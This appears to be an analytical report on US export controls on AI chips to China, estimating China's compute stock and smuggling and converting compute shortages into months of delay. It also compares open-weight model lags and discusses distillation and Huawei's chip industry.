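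ETNews gives the example of Chinese investors who set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split an AI chip into parts that each have fewer transistors than the limit, and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. At the density of TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin, a die of only 134 square millimetres has 30 billion transistors, so several dies just under the limit could together form a powerful processor. A packaging company would count the transistors in each part without knowing that the investors planned to join them.

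Honest chip designers in the five countries will now have to get approval. Small designers had relied most on the other two routes. BIS (2026) had already extended the application deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days. Foundries and packagers could also lose business. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies, including Samsung, are South Korean.

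Designers in other places, such as Taiwan and Japan, keep all three options unless their ultimate parent is in a listed country. A Chinese company could therefore still try to order chips through a front company there. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei used shell companies to have TSMC make its networking chips and server processors even after TSMC stopped making Ascend dies. Any wafers Huawei gets this way leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascends.

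A few more logic dies would help Huawei little for now, because it lacks the memory to go with them. The tighter foundry rules will matter more from about 2028, if CXMT's expansion succeeds and Huawei starts to need more logic than SMIC can supply.

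## How much the restrictions slow frontier training

AI chips in China had the computing power of about 1.9 million H100s at the end of 2025, which was 8% or 9% of the world total. Smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's computing power. In theory, a shortage of that size should put Chinese developers seven to sixteen months behind American ones, depending on how fast algorithms improve, but their best public models trail by only three or four months on most measures.

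### China's computing power by source

Epoch AI estimates that the smuggled chips total 660,000 H100e, and its figures imply that Chinese companies made or legally imported about 1.2 million H100e. The table splits the 1.2 million using Huawei's shipments in 2024 and 2025 and Nvidia's H20 sales.

| Source | In China at the end of 2025 (H100e) | Added in 2026 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled American chips | 660,000 | 50,000 to 500,000 |
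| Huawei's Ascends | 770,000 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's H20 and licensed H200 | 220,000 | 40,000 |
| Older Nvidia chips and other Chinese designs | 210,000 | 220,000 to 360,000 |
| Total | 1.9 million | 1.2 to 1.8 million |

The 210,000 is what remains of the 1.2 million, and it looks too small because it has to cover the A100s that Chinese companies bought before October 2022, the chips of every Chinese designer except Huawei, and the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia sold in China for about a year. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. Either many Ascends were still in warehouses at the end of 2025, or the legal and domestic total was higher than 1.2 million.

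Smuggling is the larger uncertainty. Depending on where smuggling falls within Epoch's interval, China has 1.5 million to 2.8 million H100 equivalents, or 7% to 13% of a world stock of roughly 22 million. In a separate count consistent with that range, Epoch staff estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

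China's stock should reach about 3.4 million H100e by the end of 2026, but its share of the world total is probably falling. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power installed each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total stock is growing at that pace, it will reach about 55 million H100e at the end of 2026, and China will have about 6% of it. The graphics cards that Chinese internet companies have ordered from Nvidia could add up to 900,000 H100e, mostly for inference.

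Without smuggled chips, China would have had 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 5% to 6% of the world total. Smuggling accounts for a smaller share of the chips added in 2026, between 4% and 28%, because Chinese factories are producing more. These figures don't include the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, which may come to several hundred thousand H100e.

### Turning a shortage into a delay

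Suppose two developers' computing power grows at the same rate, but one always has a tenth as much as the other. The smaller developer will have what the larger one has today once its own stock has grown tenfold. The time this takes is

delay in years = ln(shortage factor) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If computing power grows fivefold a year, roughly the historical trend for the largest training runs, a tenfold shortage means a delay of 2.30 ÷ 1.61 = 1.4 years.

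Developers also find better algorithms, which get the same result from less computing power. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and both developers have the improvements, each developer's effective computing power grows 5 × 6 = 30-fold a year. The delay then shrinks to 2.30 ÷ 3.40 = 0.68 years, or about eight months. Faster progress shortens the delay caused by a given shortage, although the smaller developer is still just as far behind in computing power.

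The next table gives the delay in months for several shortages.

| Shortage factor | Computing grows 2.5-fold | Computing grows 5-fold | 2.5-fold, with 6-fold better algorithms | 5-fold, with 6-fold better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 8.5 | 28 | 16 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 17 | 10 | 8 |

The United States has about 8.5 times as much computing power as China if it holds 72% of the world's stock, or 7.2 times using Bogaart and colleagues' shares. These ratios give the range of seven to sixteen months. The low end is more realistic because, unlike the high end, it accounts for developers on both sides improving their algorithms.

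Only part of this gap is due to the export controls, since American companies also spend far more on data centres. To isolate the controls' effect, we'd need to know how much China would have bought without them, which nobody can observe. If China would have held 20% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, the controls cut its stock by a factor of 2.4 and delayed it by about three months if we count algorithmic progress, or six if we don't. If it would have held 30%, the delay was between four and a half and nine months.

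Smuggling made China's stock of chips about 1.55 times as large as it would otherwise have been. By the same method, this saved China about six weeks if effective computing power grows 30-fold a year. Across Epoch's interval, the saving ranges from three or four weeks to three months.

This probably understates how much smuggling helped frontier training, because smuggled chips are better for it than most of the others in China. Until the middle of 2026, no leading Chinese model was known to have been pretrained on Chinese chips, and the H20 is too slow for pretraining. Excluding Ascends and H20s, China had about 870,000 H100e at the end of 2025, three quarters of it smuggled. Losing the smuggled chips would have cut this compute to a quarter and caused a delay of about five months. The actual delay would probably have been shorter, because developers could also rent chips abroad and the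 estimate of 210,000 H100e for other chips is probably too low.

### Where the formula can mislead

The eight-month figure holds only if both developers have the same algorithms. If Chinese developers learned every new method a year late, their algorithms would be six times less efficient, so a tenfold shortage of compute would have the same effect as a sixtyfold one. The delay would then rise from eight months to fourteen. If their methods were instead twice as efficient as the Americans', the delay would fall to under six months.

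Information about algorithms probably flows more freely out of China than into it, because Chinese developers publish more of their designs. American developers can adopt whatever works while keeping their own improvements secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Secrets leak when researchers change jobs or when outsiders infer something about how a finished model works, so it seems unlikely that Chinese developers are a full year behind in every method.

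Some algorithms also need a lot of computing power before they help much. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might save only about 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but be four times as efficient as an ordinary design in a run of 10^25. A developer with fewer chips would then have less computing power and also get less out of each method.

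The second loss is small over a tenfold gap, at least with those numbers. The benefit grows 3.6-fold while the size of the run grows 100,000-fold. If that growth is spread evenly, the benefit rises about 1.3-fold for each tenfold increase in size, so a tenfold shortage would act like a thirteenfold one and the delay would be nine months instead of eight. If a method worked only above some threshold, a developer just below it would lose more.

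Research itself takes computing power too, and this may be the most serious problem with the formula. To find out whether an idea works, researchers have to train models with it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

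A developer with equal labour and a tenth of the computing power progresses at 10^(−0.45), or about 35%, of the normal pace. If the leader's algorithms improve sixfold a year, the smaller developer's would improve only about 1.9-fold without outside help. Its total lag would then grow every year, whereas the formula gives a constant delay.

Labour in this model includes work by AI systems. Tadepalli cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI caused 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that the share is below half, because the company probably expanded its computing power for research at the same time. On either account, a developer with more chips and a better model to help its researchers can improve its algorithms faster than its rivals. Chinese developers can avoid the worst of this disadvantage by copying what others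 publish, so the length of the delay depends a lot on how much American companies keep secret.

A country's total is also a poor guide to what any one developer has. Blablová and Rahman describe a Chinese industry split between dozens of developers, which state media call the "Hundred Model War". They also report a warning from Baidu's chief executive that China has too many language models. If ten developers shared China's chips equally, each would have had about 190,000 H100e at the end of 2025. xAI, one of several leading American developers, had about 660,000, or 3.5 times as much. The formula converts that gap into a delay of four or five months.

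China could close that gap by giving a third of its chips to one developer. The government can push companies to do this, but changing who owns chips spread across three dozen half-built data centres wouldn't combine them into one cluster. Concentrating the chips would also take them away from companies that use them to serve customers.

### One training run and all other uses

A frontier training run needs only a small part of China's computing power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization of their 16-bit speed performs

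100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 operations per second

and so reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days. Smuggled chips alone could fill six such clusters. Running all year at the same utilization, China's 1.9 million H100e could perform about 2.3 × 10^28 operations, so a run of 10^26 would take less than half of 1% of the total.

That is a larger run than most of Anthropic's recent ones. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, and colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier when they came out. The count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*.

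Vladimir Nesov, replying to that post, guesses that the strongest Claude models used more than 10^26 operations, perhaps 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about three months for a run of that size. Nesov also guesses that methods developed in 2026 cut the required compute by a factor of about three, so the same model would need only 10^26 operations. Less efficient developers would need more, but even a run ten times as large would take only a few per cent of China's yearly capacity.

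Smuggled chips could support a frontier training run if one developer gets enough of them into a well-connected cluster. Export controls that let through several hundred thousand chips can't reliably prevent such a run. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any one run.

He also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two views are compatible because a developer uses most of its chips for work other than the final training run. Before that run, it carries out many smaller experiments and generates practice data. Afterwards, it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and then runs the model for users. A national chip shortage mainly affects these other uses.

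Anthropic's figures suggest how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. Pretraining loss measures how well a model can compress text before it goes through reinforcement learning (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than any of them but scores only 137. A developer that could do the pretraining but not the reinforcement learning would have missed much of the improvement.

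However, the controls may hinder reinforcement learning less than pretraining. Much of reinforcement learning is generating answers, which H20s and some Chinese chips do reasonably well and which a developer can split between separate groups of chips. Moonshot seems to have relied on reinforcement learning to make Kimi K3.1 Pro. It kept the 2.8-trillion-parameter base of the earlier Kimi K3 and gave it much more of this training, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). This account comes from Moonshot's launch post, which gives no figure for computing power.

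The shortage is easiest to see when companies have to serve users. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. MiniMax's founder also named limited computing power as the biggest constraint on its newest model. Both companies have some reason to blame a chip shortage for their problems, but Moonshot's shortage was probably real, because turning away paying customers loses revenue.

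A company short of chips can partly get around the shortage by publishing its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Other companies, including American ones with no shortage, can then run the model on their own chips. Krywko argues that this could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's own computing infrastructure. But Moonshot gives up some revenue to those companies, and it needs revenue to pay for the next model's experiments.

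### How far behind Chinese models are

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best public American models on 3 December 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measures the lag by finding when a proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis keeps comparable over time. Kimi's score of 337 matched that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released three months earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368.

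The lag depends on the date of the comparison. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in early November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. At its October launch, Kimi scored 55 on a different index from the same firm, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Earlier Chinese models were further behind at release, by 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, according to Raschka.

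Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026, slightly more than the three months in what appears to be an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Zhipu, is six to seven months behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro may not change the cyber figure much, because Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights.

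The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work. If the same difference still applies, three months understates how far behind Kimi is.

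All these figures cover open-weight models from any country, so they are only a rough guide to China. A Chinese developer that keeps its best model closed could be closer to the frontier. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure and about three months behind Kimi. Amazon can buy as many Nvidia chips as it can pay for, so having plenty of computing power is not enough to put a developer at the frontier.

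Applied to the national shortage, the formula gave a delay of at least seven months, about twice the lag on most public measures. If effective computing power grows 30-fold a year, a three-month lag corresponds to a shortage factor of about 2.3, and a four-month lag to about 3.1. The shortage may really be that much smaller for leading Chinese developers than for the country as a whole, because they rent chips abroad and can use a larger share of their chips for development. They may also be unusually efficient, or the public comparison may miss part of the American lead.

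It does leave out American companies' unreleased models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three such models by November 2026. The strongest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points between June and November, or about 1.9 a month. At that rate, the unreleased model is about three and a half months ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has an internal model with a lower pretraining loss than its public ones.

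Adding those months to Kimi's lag puts the best public Chinese model six or seven months behind the best American model that outsiders know of. This estimate is rough because it combines two indexes, and Chinese developers may also have unreleased models, but it is close to the seven or eight months the formula gives. Anthropic's unreleased models also matter most for further research, because its staff can use them months before anyone in China can.

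### Learning from American models' answers

Chinese developers can also make up for a lack of chips by training on the output of American models, a method called distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way and have accused Chinese developers of doing it.

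Distillation saves computing power because the student model doesn't have to find good answers by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model might try a hard programming task hundreds of times before it succeeds once. A teacher model that can already do the task supplies a working solution immediately, often with some of the reasoning behind it.

It is also cheap. Suppose a developer collects 10 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, or 50 billion tokens. Willison gives prices that imply $20 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, so the answers would cost about $1 million. Training a model with 48 billion active parameters on them would take

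6 × 48 × 10^9 × 50 × 10^9 ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations

which 1,000 H100s could do in about ten hours. Meituan's pretraining run for LongCat-2.0, a model of that size, took about 700 times as many operations. Chip controls have practically no effect on work this small.

The student still needs a good base, however, because a weak model can imitate the style of an expert answer without learning to solve new problems. A developer therefore has to do most of the pretraining anyway. The teacher's owner can hide the model's reasoning, limit suspicious accounts and block customers from China, though they may then go through resellers. A student mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so a developer that relies on distillation would find it hard to take the lead.

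Chinese developers also can't distil models they can't access. If distillation is important, Chinese models should follow American releases closely but stay well behind the models that American companies haven't released. The three-month lag behind public American models and the longer lag behind Anthropic's internal model fit that pattern, but they would also fit if Chinese developers were doing good work of their own with fewer chips. Moonshot credits its own reinforcement learning for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and nobody outside the company knows how much American models contributed, if at all.

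Holding models back would therefore protect an American lead better than chip controls do in this respect, but developers would lose the revenue from releasing them. Anthropic and OpenAI delay releases for other reasons, including safety testing, and longer delays would also lengthen the Chinese lag.

### Whether the controls speed up China's chip industry

Critics, including Nvidia, argue that the controls will eventually be self-defeating. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. Its share had fallen to 50% by May 2025, according to remarks by Jensen Huang that Blablová and Rahman cite. Much of the money that used to go to Nvidia now goes to Huawei and other Chinese companies, which can spend it on research. Their customers also help improve Chinese software by using it.

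Meituan's long effort to train on Chinese chips is some evidence for this. If enough companies do the same, Huawei's software could become good enough for developers to choose it freely, and Nvidia would struggle to win them back even if the US government lifted every restriction.

However, the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. Blablová and Rahman point out that its 2017 plan for AI already listed hardware as a weakness, and large subsidies followed. To protect Chinese chipmakers, Beijing also held back purchases of the H20 and H200 after Washington allowed them, so it would probably have supported those chipmakers without the controls too, though perhaps with less urgency and less help from private customers.

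Extra demand also can't help Huawei much while it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so another order from Alibaba mainly raises the price. Restrictions on finished chips send customers to Huawei, but restrictions on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many of them it can supply. China is still more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain, according to Epoch AI research that Stewart (2026) summarises in *The Epoch Brief*.

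By a rough calculation, the controls would leave China with less computing power in 2028 even if they had brought Huawei's growth forward by a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e in 2028 from Chinese memory, or 1% of Nvidia's output. An extra year of growth would raise that to about 4 million, based on interpolation between Epoch's figures for 2028 and its optimistic case for 2030. Without controls on chips, China could get the same extra 3 million by buying 3% of Nvidia's output that year, and it would probably buy much more.

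After 2030 the balance is less certain. A Chinese industry that had become competitive a few years early could supply its own developers and sell abroad, and export controls could not undo that. People who expect the most important advances in AI before 2030 should give much more weight to the computing power China lacks now. Slower progress would give them more reason to worry about Huawei in the 2030s.

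The controls may also have made Chinese developers more efficient, since they have had to get more out of each chip. But a twofold gain in efficiency would only narrow an eightfold gap to a fourfold one. When Chinese developers publish their methods, American companies can use them too, on many more chips.

### Developers in other countries

According to Bogaart and colleagues, countries other than the United States and China held about 18% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or roughly 4 million H100e. American companies control some of that. A developer in France or Japan can buy Nvidia's chips without a licence, so the main limit on its frontier training is money, because 100,000 H100-class chips cost billions of dollars. In the five countries that the November rule singles out, companies without an American parent also have to wait for a licence. A three-month wait delays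 a project by about three months if the developer has no other chips, and a refusal could stop it. Renting from an American cloud company in the same country is probably the quickest alternative. Most developers in these countries would not have pretrained a frontier model anyway, so the controls have little effect on their frontier training. These developers can adapt Kimi K3.1 Pro or another open-weight model with a few hundred chips.
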